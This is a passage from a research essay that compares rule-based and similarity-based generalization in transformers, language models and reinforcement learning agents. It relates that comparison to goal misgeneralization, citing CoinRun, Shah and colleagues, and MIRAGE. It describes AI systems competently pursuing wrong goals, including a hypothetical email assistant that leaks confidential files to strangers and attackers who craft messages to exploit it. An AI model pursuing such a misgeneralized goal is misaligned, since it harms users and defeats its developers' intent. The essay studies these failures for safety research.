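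The transformers could also learn to generalize from context by rule. In a further experiment, Chan and colleagues trained them on partial exposure sequences in which the correct label for BX was always the same as BW's. The stimuli and labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorizing them would not help. After this training, the exemplar bias disappeared, and the transformers applied the rule every time in new sequences. Larger networks, more attention heads and more classes had not removed the bias. However, the training rewarded the same answer that the test counted as rule-based, so the experiment shows that transformers can learn to use context this way, but not that ordinary text teaches them to.

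The finding about learning in weights may not hold for other networks. Dasgupta and colleagues' networks also learned in their weights, and they were partly exemplar-based even when the features were equally easy. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) goes further, describing learning in weights as a kind of lookup table that fails on new combinations of features. Some of this disagreement could come from the tasks. In Chan and colleagues' test, one feature determines the label, so a network can label BX correctly by ignoring the other. That wouldn't work on a task where the right answer depends on combining both features.

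### Language models of three sizes

Chan and colleagues then tried the test on a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict web text. The prompt described coloured shapes and gave them nonsense names. In one version, a red triangle and a red square were both "hib" and a blue square was "fep", and the model had to name a blue triangle. The prompt repeated each example six times in shuffled order. The researchers averaged the results over four wordings of the descriptions, such as "a circle that is red", because the choice of wording made no important difference.

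The control condition, also called the cue conflict condition, measured the model's existing preference between colour and shape. It kept only the red triangle and the blue square, so both features predicted the name equally well. The model tended to go by colour, unlike people, who tend to go by shape. Chan and colleagues then measured how much more often the model followed a feature when a simple rule supported it than in the control condition.

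The increase appeared both when colour predicted the name and when shape did. Because the 70-billion-parameter model followed whichever feature the examples supported, its preference for colour can't explain the result. Chan and colleagues call the result partly rule-based because the model didn't always follow the rule. It occasionally gave a name that wasn't in the prompt. The increase was smaller in a 7-billion-parameter model and almost absent in a 1-billion-parameter model.

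Under the similarity model, this comparison seems, if anything, strict. With equal attention to both features, the model predicts 50% in the control condition and 45% under partial exposure, because the additional example supports the other name. A language model that only added up similarities should therefore have followed the predictive feature slightly less often under partial exposure than in the control condition. The 70-billion-parameter model followed it more often, which it could have done by shifting its attention towards that feature, as in the worked example.

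Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains much rule-like structure and that only large models pick it up. Their suggestion fits the difference between the language models and the small transformers, but they didn't vary the language models' training text. They also tested only three sizes of model from one family, with two obvious features per object. None of the models had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers couldn't test what the models would do with categories learned in their weights, because that would have required retraining them on controlled data.

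### Why context might favour similarity

The way transformers read their context may explain the small networks' exemplar bias. An attention head, one of the components that move information between positions in a text, compares the current position with earlier ones and takes a weighted average of what it finds there. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, simplified a small transformer until it had one such head and a separate network for memorizing. If each context item x_j has a label ℓ_j of +1 or −1, and the item to be labelled is x, the head contributes

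w × Σ exp(β x_j·x) ℓ_j ÷ Σ exp(β x_j·x)

Here x_j·x is large when the two items are alike, β sets how much more weight the head gives to close matches, and w scales the head's output. This is nearly the generalized context model, with each example weighted in proportion to the exponential of its similarity. If each shared feature contributes one half to x_j·x, a β of about 3.2 gives AX, AW and BW weights in the ratio 0.2 to 0.04 to 0.2, as in the table above. A single head that treats all features equally would therefore be exemplar-based on the partial exposure test. Real transformers have many layers, and the earlier ones can change which features a later head compares.

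Nguyen and Reddy studied when a transformer learns to use its context at all, and didn't test held-out feature combinations. Their transformers saw labelled items, one of which was always an exact copy of the item to be labelled, so a network could either look up the copy's label or memorize every item's label. Networks memorized when training included far fewer than about 10,000 different items, and learned to look up the label instead when it included far more. Near that threshold, otherwise identical networks learned one strategy or the other depending on their random starting point.

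Nguyen and Reddy argue that having more items leads their network to use context because it slows memorization, not because the network runs out of room to memorize. Slower memorization gives the attention head time to become useful. If the network finishes memorizing first, it makes no errors that could push the head to improve. Their title calls the use of context "generalization", but the network learns to match a new item with an example. Varied training data can therefore teach a model to rely on context while it remains entirely exemplar-based.

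### Variety of tasks in training

The number of items or tasks doesn't measure how different they are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) varied the range of tasks. Each task was a linear function of ten inputs, and the transformer saw up to 50 examples of it before predicting another output. The function's ten coefficients give a direction, which corresponds to a point on a sphere. The researchers trained the transformer only on functions whose directions were within a certain angle of a fixed one, then tested it on functions from the rest of the sphere.

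Transformers trained on arrows up to about 120° from the centre of the training range worked well only on functions within that range. Transformers trained on a wider range did about equally well on every function, including functions whose arrows pointed almost directly away from the centre. With noisy examples, the switch occurred at about 135°. Making the transformers deeper didn't change the angle of the switch.

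This switch is surprising because a learner that made the best possible use of training functions from only one part of the sphere would expect new functions to come from there too, and would choose the function in that part that best fits the examples. Some transformers trained on narrower ranges, from about 45°, already did better than such a learner would on functions outside their training range. After the switch, the transformers performed much like least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data, which does not treat any function as more likely than another.

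Before the switch, a transformer can behave as if an unfamiliar task were a more familiar one. This resembles exemplar-based generalization, except that the similarity is between whole tasks rather than between cases within a task. An email assistant like this might follow the most similar common policy even when the examples in its prompt clearly demonstrate an unusual one.

However, the switch required a very wide range. In ten dimensions, the arrows within 120° of a fixed direction cover about 94% of the sphere. Goddard and colleagues found roughly the same threshold in three dimensions, where those arrows cover 75%. Their transformers generalized to functions quite unlike any in training, but only after training on most of the possible range.

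The number of training tasks also affected how well the transformers generalized. In 480 further training runs with between 4 and 2,048 functions, some transformers failed on all new functions, some succeeded only on new functions from the training range, and some also succeeded on functions outside it. The experiments concern smooth numerical functions, so the 120° threshold has no direct counterpart for instructions or email. Goddard and colleagues also cite studies in which transformers failed after other kinds of change, such as when the inputs rather than the functions came from a new range.

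### Models for tables

Tabular foundation models provide a more realistic test of learning from context, because people use them for actual predictions on data with many features. These transformers receive a table in which some rows have labels, such as past customers marked by whether they repaid a loan, and predict the labels of the remaining rows without further training.

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?*, from 2026, adapts controlled experiments on rules and exemplars to six tabular foundation models. Models with similar accuracy could generalize quite differently. Their behavior was generally more exemplar-based in early layers and became more rule-based in deeper ones. So the two kinds of generalization that Chan and colleagues found in different networks may both occur within a single network, at different depths.

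Another study of tabular models found similarity-based prediction even in late layers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for simple procedures that reproduce the answers of three model families on 49 datasets. For TabPFNv2, the best match was a vote among the labelled rows at a late layer, weighted by the model's attention to each row. When they forced the model to attend to all rows equally at that layer, its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common label. A similar vote approximated Mitra's answers, though less closely. TabICLv2 behaved as if it averaged the rows of each class and chose the class with the nearest average, much as in the prototype theory of human categorization.

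These findings are compatible with rule-based answers. Biloš and colleagues describe TabPFNv2's vote as using a learned similarity, and the vote takes place after earlier layers have transformed the rows. If those layers have made the relevant feature prominent, rows that agree on it will have almost identical representations, and the vote will follow that feature. The 96% learner in the worked example did the same thing with attention weights. Biloš and colleagues didn't withhold combinations of features, so their results can't show how many features determine the answer for a new case.

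### The closest tests on newer language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Chan and colleagues' test on current language models. The nearest equivalent is *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 openly available models with up to 13 billion parameters.

The prompts teach a small invented language whose word endings mark two features, such as size and number. Some examples show one feature at a time, with -or for "big" and -nak for "many". Others show three of the four possible combinations. The model must then produce the fourth, "big many", for a new word, "wug". Combining the endings gives "wug-or-nak". Copying both endings from the most similar example, a word for one big thing, gives "wug-or-um".

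Like partial exposure, the design withholds one combination out of four. But Chan and colleagues' models could follow the rule by ignoring a feature, whereas Yang and colleagues' models have to use both features and combine the results. Yang and colleagues' prompts also give the models more help by demonstrating every ending separately. The table shows each model's probability for the copied answer as a share of its total probability for these two answers.

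| Model family | Probability on the copied answer, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M: 91%; 1.4B: 75%; 2.8B: 73%; 6.9B: 83%; 12B: 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 1B: 58%; 7B: 21%; 13B: 16% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 86%; 1.5B: 49%; 3B: 10%; 7B: 2% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 50%; 1.7B: 9%; 4B: 1%; 8B: 0% |
| Gemma-3 | 4B: 9% |

Within the OLMo-2 and Qwen families, larger models copied less, consistent with the trend Chan and colleagues found. But Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model mostly copied, while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters rarely did. Size alone evidently doesn't determine how much a model copies, and a trend observed in one family may be specific to that family.

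The amount of training also matters. Yang and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B through training. The requested feature began to affect the model's choice more than the conflicting example did somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read). The model needed about 1.5 trillion tokens to pick the right answer from four options more often than chance, and about 3.6 trillion to write it unprompted on even 15% of trials.

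The models also depended on the examples that showed one feature at a time. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-2-7B ranked the correct answer first on at least 45% of prompts in every variation except the one that left these examples out and showed only combinations. That variation is the closest to the original partial exposure test, but it is harder because the model must infer which ending belongs to which feature.

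Yang and colleagues also tried to train models to stop copying. They took a 1.7-billion-parameter model that put 82% of the probability on the copied answer and continued its training on ordinary text, replacing 3% of the text with documents that defined endings and then used them. After 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share was near zero. In a smaller model, the training worked equally well when the documents never required the model to handle unseen combinations, which is what the test measured.

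This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that suitable data can remove an exemplar bias, but the improvement was narrow. Five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got better at the endings task after Yang and colleagues gave them similar training, but showed no general improvement on other tests of combining known parts. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on a different set of exercises, rewritten from real documents, raised its accuracy at classifying questions with made-up labels in the prompt by 17.6 percentage points, but did not change its tendency to copy word endings.

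## What each mode predicts for goal misgeneralization

When a prompt fits two different goals, models that extend goals by rule should misgeneralize differently from models that extend them by similarity.

### Telling a goal failure from a capability failure

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by distinguishing what a model could do from the goals its behaviour already fits. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning can mean a little extra training or just a better prompt.

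A model misgeneralizes its goal in a new setting if it is capable of achieving the intended goal there but behaves in a way that fits some other goal instead. If no quick tuning would enable it to achieve the intended goal, it lacks the capability. If its behaviour doesn't fit any goal, the model has broken down.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could find the order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though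 it could observe the penalties. It scored far below zero, while an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

The same test works if the email assistant wrongly sends a stranger a file. The developer can add a sentence to the prompt saying that a human must handle outside mail even if it has an attachment. If the assistant then escalates such messages, it was already capable of pursuing the intended goal.

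Deciding whether behaviour serves some other goal is harder. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) propose comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour: that it is pursuing some reward, or that it is a "device" carrying out a fixed routine. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that a policy was pursuing a reward when it always walked to the place where the goal used to be. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck elsewhere.

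In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for goal misgeneralization, under which the system must perform as well as possible on the wrong goal and very badly on the right one in the new setting. They prove that if two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour later, a training method with no preference among the best-performing agents may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

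### The email assistant under each mode

When the outside message with an attachment arrives, a rule-based assistant escalates it because of the sender. An exemplar-based assistant that weighs the sender and the attachment equally has a 45% chance of escalating it.

Suppose a hundred such messages arrive. If the company wants a human to see everything from outside, the rule-based assistant makes no mistakes, and the exemplar-based one wrongly answers about 55. If the company wants customers' order forms processed automatically, the rule-based assistant wrongly escalates all hundred, and the exemplar-based one wrongly escalates about 45. So the rule-based assistant handles either all of these messages correctly or none of them, while the exemplar-based one is wrong about half the time under both policies. Wrong replies are also more serious than wrong escalations, because a reply may leak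 a file, while an escalation wastes a few minutes.

The 45% figure assumes that the assistant picks its action at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Many developers instead set a model to choose the most probable action, in which case the assistant would answer every message identical to this one. But real messages vary, and when the evidence is this evenly balanced, almost any detail can change which action is most probable.

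As a remedy, Shah and colleagues discuss a system that could keep track of every goal that fits its examples and defer to a human when those goals imply different actions, so it wouldn't have to guess which goal is right. The two possible policies imply different actions for this message, so the assistant would escalate it. Shah and colleagues warn that a system that acts only when every goal allows it may be too cautious, because at least one goal that fits the examples will usually rule the action out.

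### Predictions for other new cases

The table extends this reasoning to other situations. Its entries are inferences from theories of categorization rather than experimental findings, and they describe the two ends of the continuum.

| Situation | Rule-based model | Exemplar-based model |
|---|---|---|
| A withheld combination of familiar features | Follows the feature that explains the examples | Is torn between the nearest examples |
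| A case far from every example | Applies the rule as usual | Gives the answer of the least distant examples |
| An added irrelevant feature | Gives the same answer | Moves toward the examples that share the feature |
| A growing number of contrary examples | Keeps the rule, perhaps with exceptions, then changes abruptly | Changes a little with each example |
| Added varied examples | Drops a wrong rule everywhere once an example excludes it | Improves mainly on cases near the new examples |
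| An added reason | Chooses a rule that fits the reason, even for unfamiliar cases | Changes only if the reason changes which features it attends to |

In the generalized context model, moving a case further beyond all the examples multiplies its similarity to each of them by the same factor. That factor cancels when the model calculates each answer's share of the total similarity, so the answer stays the same as at the edge of the familiar range. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) describes an experiment by Mark McDaniel and colleagues in which participants learned a V-shaped relationship from values near the bottom of the V. Some then correctly predicted higher values further out, while others showed the same pattern as the model and kept their predictions within the range they had seen.

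Neither kind of assistant would therefore treat a court summons as alarming. The rule-based one would treat it as outside mail, and the exemplar-based one would treat it much like the outside letter in its prompt. Other exemplar models behave differently. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* describes a computer model whose exemplar process outputs "not a member" when no remembered example is similar enough to be retrieved.

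Exceptions separate the two modes more clearly. A later experiment in *Rule-based extrapolation* (2008) found, as Erickson and Kruschke had, that people follow the rule even for cases similar to a known exception. If the email assistant's examples include an exception in which it answers one outside supplier, an exemplar-based assistant will also reply to a stranger who writes like that supplier, but a rule-based one will not.

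**Irrelevant features.** Suppose the inside message with the attachment was marked urgent and the other two examples were not. The sender still explains every decision, so urgency is irrelevant. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, an exemplar-based assistant escalates an outside message with an attachment 71% of the time when the message isn't marked urgent, but 16% of the time when it is. An assistant that puts nearly all its attention on the sender escalates the message 95% or 96% of the time in both cases.

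*Ignore Similarity If You Can* describes experiments by Hahn and colleagues with a perfect rule. New items varied in how closely they resembled the examples, but only on features that the rule didn't mention. People made errors on 5% to 9% of items, yet they were faster to accept items that resembled the examples. A language model might likewise give the same answer to similar and dissimilar items but assign it different probabilities, and a tester who looked only at the answers would miss the effect.

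**Contrary examples.** Suppose the prompt shows the assistant escalating ten outside messages without attachments, and the developer adds examples in which it answered similar messages instead. An exemplar-based assistant's chance of escalating another such message falls from 98% to 89% after one contrary example, 66% after five and 49% after ten. A rule-based assistant's chance should hold steady for a while and then drop abruptly.

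The evidence for the jump comes from people discovering a rule, not giving one up. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) lined up participants' results by the moment each person reached a high standard. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 96% between one block of six trials and the next. When averaged by practice time, accuracy rose smoothly, because people discovered the rule at different times. Averaging a language model's answers over many prompts could hide a jump in the same way. COVIS was among the models that couldn't reproduce these jumps, so not every rule theory predicts an abrupt change.

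**Varied examples and reasons.** In the version with urgent messages, the developer could add one example in which a non-urgent outside message with an attachment is escalated. This raises the exemplar-based assistant's escalation rate from 71% to 94% for messages just like the example, but only from 16% to 54% for urgent outside messages with attachments, so those need their own example. If a rule-based assistant had adopted the wrong rule, "escalate outside mail without attachments", the same example would rule it out for both urgent and ordinary messages.

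The prediction about reasons is the least certain, because the classic theories don't cover how people use reasons. A developer might explain that strangers sometimes try to trick the company into sending confidential files. A rule-based assistant could use this explanation to choose between the policies that fit the examples. In an exemplar model, the explanation can only work by changing the attention weights. If it moved nearly all the attention to the sender, an exemplar-based assistant would behave much like the rule-based one.

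### Two shapes of failure

A model that has picked up the wrong rule pursues the wrong goal consistently. The assistant that escalates all outside mail will escalate every order form, however it is worded, and an observer could describe its goal in one sentence. A model that relies on similarity may escalate one customer's order and process another's because the second was marked urgent. Each action is competent, but there may be no simpler way to describe the model's goal than to list the cases. Friedl and colleagues' definition would probably exclude such behaviour, because the model's actions aren't optimal for any recognizable goal. Shah and colleagues' looser definition could count it as goal misgeneralization if the model's behaviour can be described as performing some substantial task.

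Similarity can still produce consistent behaviour within one conversation, because the model's own replies become part of its context and serve as new examples. The exemplar-based assistant has a 45% chance of escalating an outside message that has an attachment. If it answers the first such message, its chance of escalating the next one falls to 14%, and if it escalates the first, the chance rises to 83%. Two copies of the assistant with the same prompt could therefore settle into opposite habits, and each would appear to follow a policy.

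If a model has learned a wrong rule, one test on the right case, such as an order form, reveals the problem and lets the tester predict all the other mistakes. But the tester has to think of trying that case. Shah and colleagues point out that many features never vary during training, and that a goal can come to depend on any of them. In their example, a scheduling assistant learned before the Covid pandemic to book restaurants for a user who liked meeting friends there. Nobody could have discovered from its ordinary work that it had learned "book restaurants" rather than "book what she prefers".

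Failures based on similarity are likely to turn up sooner in ordinary use, because they are scattered over many kinds of cases. They are also harder to rule out. A model that is wrong on 55% of one kind of message has a 45% chance of passing one test and about a 9% chance of passing three independent ones. Repeating the same message doesn't help if the model always gives its most probable answer, so the tester has to vary the details without knowing which ones matter. Finding one mistake also doesn't help much in predicting where the next one will be.

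Shah and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues both argue that coherent failures are more harmful than breakdowns. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal can use everything it knows to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one mostly causes accidents. Part of this argument also applies to the comparison between rules and similarity, because a harmful plan with ten steps requires the system to keep pursuing the same goal. If it had an independent 90% chance of keeping to the wrong goal at each step, it would finish the plan only about 35% of the time.

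But a system that extends goals by similarity can still act competently, and many harms need only one step. If the assistant emails a confidential file to a stranger, the harm is done even if it would have escalated a slightly different request. An attacker could also exploit similarity by making messages look like the ones that the assistant answers. Wrong rules are therefore probably more dangerous in systems that carry out long plans unsupervised, while similarity is probably more dangerous in systems that make many separate decisions, each of which could do damage.

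### CoinRun and the wrong simple rule

The best-known cases of goal misgeneralization come from reinforcement learning, where training stores the goal in the weights. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game where an agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

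The agent learned a simple but wrong rule, "move right". To test whether it had instead learned to run to the wall at the end of the level, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. One part of the system estimates how promising a situation is, and it had learned something different. It gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

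CoinRun is weaker evidence for rule-based generalization than it appears. The coin and the right-hand end always occurred together in training, as the two features do in the cue conflict condition of Dasgupta and colleagues' test. An agent that goes right after such training may just have a feature-level bias toward position. The coin also had some influence on the agent's behavior, since the agent missed the coin less often than one that couldn't see it would have.

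In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This again shows which feature the agent favoured, but not whether it would have ignored one feature if training had shown that only the other mattered.

The experiments provide more evidence about contrary examples. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. In a maze where the agent looked for cheese, the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around one corner, and made that region larger for each new agent. The agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. The results improved as the region grew, which looks like gradual change, but they don't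 establish whether any single agent switched suddenly.

### Goals that spread by similarity

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, May 2026) tested many more new situations. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents were trained on one goal, and others on one goal and then another. The main analysis covered 108 agents with different training histories. They put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

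The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. The scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

The agents mostly valued objects that shared features with their goals, and shape usually counted for more than colour. Brown and Young built a model of how training creates these values. According to the model, if an agent starts out neutral and trains on a goal g, the value it gives to another object o is proportional to

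similarity(o, g) ÷ similarity(g, g)

In this model, the similarity of two objects is the sum of the fitted similarities between each feature of one and each feature of the other. With Brown and Young's estimates, an agent trained on a red cross values a blue cross about 63% as much as the red one and a red ring about 25% as much. It gives a blue plus sign a slightly negative value. This is generalization by similarity, although the model adds the feature similarities, while Medin and Schaffer's context model multiplies them.

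These results suggest that generalizing by similarity can be coherent too. The agents extended their goals to other objects in proportion to the features those objects shared with the goal object, and their preferences were consistent enough to predict. A model that relies on similarity can have something like a goal, such as "get things like red crosses", if it always weighs features the same way.

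Some of the results look more like rule use. Agents that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but valued the cross shape much less than agents that trained only on a red cross. Red was already enough to find the goal, so they learned little about the shape. Psychologists call this blocking. A rule-based learner would similarly ignore features it doesn't need, but gradual learning without any search for a rule can also produce blocking.

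Agents also continued to value the features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. Predicting what an agent will do in a new situation therefore requires knowing its earlier training as well as its latest.

Brown and Young used one network design, one kind of maze and a single training run for each history, so some of their findings may be specific to that setting. For example, their agents favoured shape, while Langosco and colleagues' maze agent favoured colour.

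### Training on the cases that expose the wrong goal

Adding varied examples should help under both modes, but a developer has to know which ones to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a way to find them automatically. Regret is the gap between the most reward an agent could have got in a level and the reward it did get. Ordinary training raises the agent's average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. In minimax regret training, an adversary instead looks for the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those.

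Ordinary training can fail to correct a wrong goal because the cases that expose it are rare. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and going to the corner instead of the cheese lowers the reward in only 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 of reward on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible result, it may produce that agent.

An adversary changes this because it can fill training with those revealing levels. In the basic version of the theory, the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret on every level. An agent within 0.01 of the minimax optimum therefore has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training. The proof assumes that the adversary can produce the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them.

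In the experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of three environments until about 10% of the levels were revealing. In the third, about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer revealing levels. In the maze where the cheese was normally in the corner, all of them worked when 1% of levels were revealing. But in a game where the agent collected keys to open chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it misestimated the best possible reward, which it based on the agent's own past scores.

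The method's success isn't evidence for either mode, because it can work on both kinds of agent. For a rule-based agent, the adversary finds a case that refutes the wrong rule, and for an exemplar-based agent, it keeps adding examples wherever the agent still fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested some agents with the cheese in 122 different positions. As training improved, the agents succeeded with a larger share of the positions. An agent that succeeded with only some of them hadn't fully adopted either "go to the cheese" or "go to the corner". Similarity would predict this partial success, but some positions may also just be easier to reach.

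### From weights to context

These experiments show that a competent system can pursue a goal that merely accompanied the intended one in training, and that a few cases where the two goals differ can sometimes prevent this. But they can't show how a language model extends a goal from its prompt. Brown and Young's agents trained for three million steps in each stage, and every reward could change their weights, whereas the email assistant reads a handful of examples and its weights stay the same. Chan and colleagues' small transformers generalized by rule from information in their weights and by similarity from information in their context, so even the same kind of network may generalize differently from the two sources.

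The agents also started training with no prior data about coins or cheese, while a language model's training data includes a great deal about email, strangers and confidential files. That background could make the intended goal easier to infer, or it could lead the model to a familiar policy that the company doesn't want. The agents also received no written instructions or explanations. If Langosco and colleagues' agent had been able to read "get the coin", it might have looked for the coin from the start, or it might still have learned to run right because that worked in every level.

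## What language models infer from examples alone

Researchers test what a language model infers from examples alone by putting examples in its context, with no instruction that contradicts them, and then giving it new cases. Their conclusions seem to conflict. One study found that language models reason poorly by rule but use nearby examples well, and another found that they learn logical rules about as well as people do.

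### Stating a rule and answering a new case

In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) showed models five examples of a rule that turns one list of digits into another. If the rule is that [A, B, C] becomes [B+C, B+C, C], then [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. From the same examples, the model had to state the rule in one task and give the output for a new list in the other. A program built the rules from five operations: adding numbers, copying them, swapping them, multiplying and shifting them, and filling positions with a constant. The researchers also presented the same rules as trades of goods and as Python functions, and adapted them to strings of letters.

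Models usually did better at answering than at stating the rule. The table shows the results for plain lists.

| Model | 3 numbers per list: stated rule / new case | 5 numbers | 8 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47% / 68% | 58% / 63% | 46% / 42% |
| GPT-4o | 41% / 68% | 35% / 58% | 33% / 42% |
| Claude 3.5 | 44% / 79% | 22% / 65% | 24% / 46% |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the models' correct answers mostly don't depend on finding the correct rule. The gap between the models' accuracy on answers and on stated rules is weak evidence for this by itself, because a rule that is wrong in some respect can still give the right answer to a question. For example, a model that mistakes "copy the third number" for "write a 7" will be right whenever the third number is 7.

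To check whether lucky guesses could explain the gap, the researchers corrupted one of three examples, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three-quarters on both tasks. Its answers therefore depended on the examples, but it could still have been using a partly correct rule.

Comparing two prompts gives better evidence. GPT-4o got 76% of the new lists right when it answered directly, but only 56% when the prompt told it to write down a rule first and then apply it. It stated the correct rule 46% of the time under both prompts. If GPT-4o had already been applying the rule it could write down, writing it first should have made little difference. Its direct answers evidently drew on something more accurate than its stated rules.

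Five examples can also fit more than one rule, so a model that states the "wrong" one may have made a reasonable choice. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) removed this ambiguity by using 100 or 200 labelled examples that only one rule could explain. Each case had several attributes with a low, medium or high value, and a rule might require two particular attributes to be high. The four models tested, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, often predicted the labels of new cases accurately but still failed to state the whole rule. Ambiguous examples therefore can't explain all of the gap.

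The models tended to mistakenly include attributes that didn't matter and to accept too many values of those that did. A learner towards the exemplar end of the continuum would tend to make the first mistake, because it uses more features than it needs. Telling the models which attributes and values mattered helped them substantially, but adding one plausible, unnecessary value to this information could undo much of the benefit.

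### The influence of nearby examples

MIRAGE also tested reliance on similar examples directly, by controlling how close the examples were to the new case. Li, Cao and colleagues defined the distance between two lists as the largest difference between numbers in the same position, so [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] are 1 apart. In some sets of examples, every number was within 1 of the corresponding number in the new list. In other sets, only some of the numbers were, and in the rest, none were. The table shows how often GPT-4o answered correctly after five examples with five numbers each.

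| Form of the task | Random examples | All numbers close | Some numbers close | No numbers close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 66% | 84% | 69% | 49% |
| Trades | 36% | 52% | 35% | 23% |
| Python functions | 71% | 84% | 72% | 57% |
| Letter strings | 46% | 63% | 50% | 36% |

Close examples helped in every form of the task, and still helped when the model saw three or eight examples instead of five. With eight, GPT-4o got 86% of the plain lists right when the examples were close and 61% when they were far away.

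To test how far this success extended, the researchers gave GPT-4o five more cases for each problem where it had got the original new case right. These cases were at various distances from the original one. In one test with close examples, GPT-4o correctly answered over 90% of the additional cases within a distance of 1. Its accuracy fell as the distance grew, and in another test it was only about 50% over the full range of lists. Spreading out the examples extended the model's success further.

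This pattern fits generalization by similarity, but GPT-4o can't have just copied the output of the nearest example. If [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7], copying would give the wrong answer for [3, 4, 7], because the first two numbers should be 11. GPT-4o had to adjust the output, and it did so correctly in about half of all cases, even when they could be far from the examples. DeLosh and colleagues' model of human learning similarly retrieves the nearest examples and extends a line through them.

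A model that had adopted a wrong rule could also do worse on cases further from the examples. Rules that agree on a set of examples often agree on similar cases but differ on more distant ones. "Copy the third number" and "write a 7" give nearly the same output as long as the third number stays close to 7. Spreading out the examples eliminates more of the wrong rules, so it would help this model too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the distance between the test cases and the examples without changing which rules fit the examples.

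The form of the examples also mattered. GPT-4o and the other models did best when the examples and the new case had the same form, such as lists, and less well when the examples were lists and the new case was a trade that followed the same rule. A learner that had found the abstract rule should have been able to apply it to the trade, unless it had trouble recognizing the trade as the same problem.

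### Logical rules, learned by models and people

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, came to a more favourable conclusion using an experiment that Steven Piantadosi and colleagues had run with people in 2016. A learner sees sets of one to five objects, has to work out which ones are "wudsy", and sees the right labels after each set. The objects come in three sizes, three colours and three shapes. Of the 112 rules for what counts as wudsy, 34 depend only on the object's own features, as in "blue or small". The other 78 also involve the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object".

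In the first experiment, GPT-4's accuracy over the last quarter of the objects was 98.7% on rules about an object's own features, compared with 93.2% for people. On rules that involved other objects, GPT-4 got 73.7% right and people got 79.2%. Gemma-7B, a much smaller model from Google, was closer to people on these rules, at 78.4%.

The scores on the easier rules are weak evidence of whether the models found a rule. Each list contained about 75 objects, but only 27 different objects were possible. If the objects were drawn evenly, about 90% of those in the last quarter of a list had already appeared with their labels. A learner that remembered every label it had seen and guessed the rest would get about 96% of that quarter right. Remembering labels doesn't work when an object's label depends on the other objects in the set, and on those rules GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-2, a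 far weaker model from 2019, which scored 70.9% on a shorter version of the task.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its current rule before labelling each set, and its labels matched that rule 96% of the time. Loo and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule and the labels came from a common representation, but GPT-4 may simply have applied the rule it had just written. Its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 93.4% on the easier rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% on the harder ones. GPT-4o also did worse in MIRAGE when it had to write a rule first.

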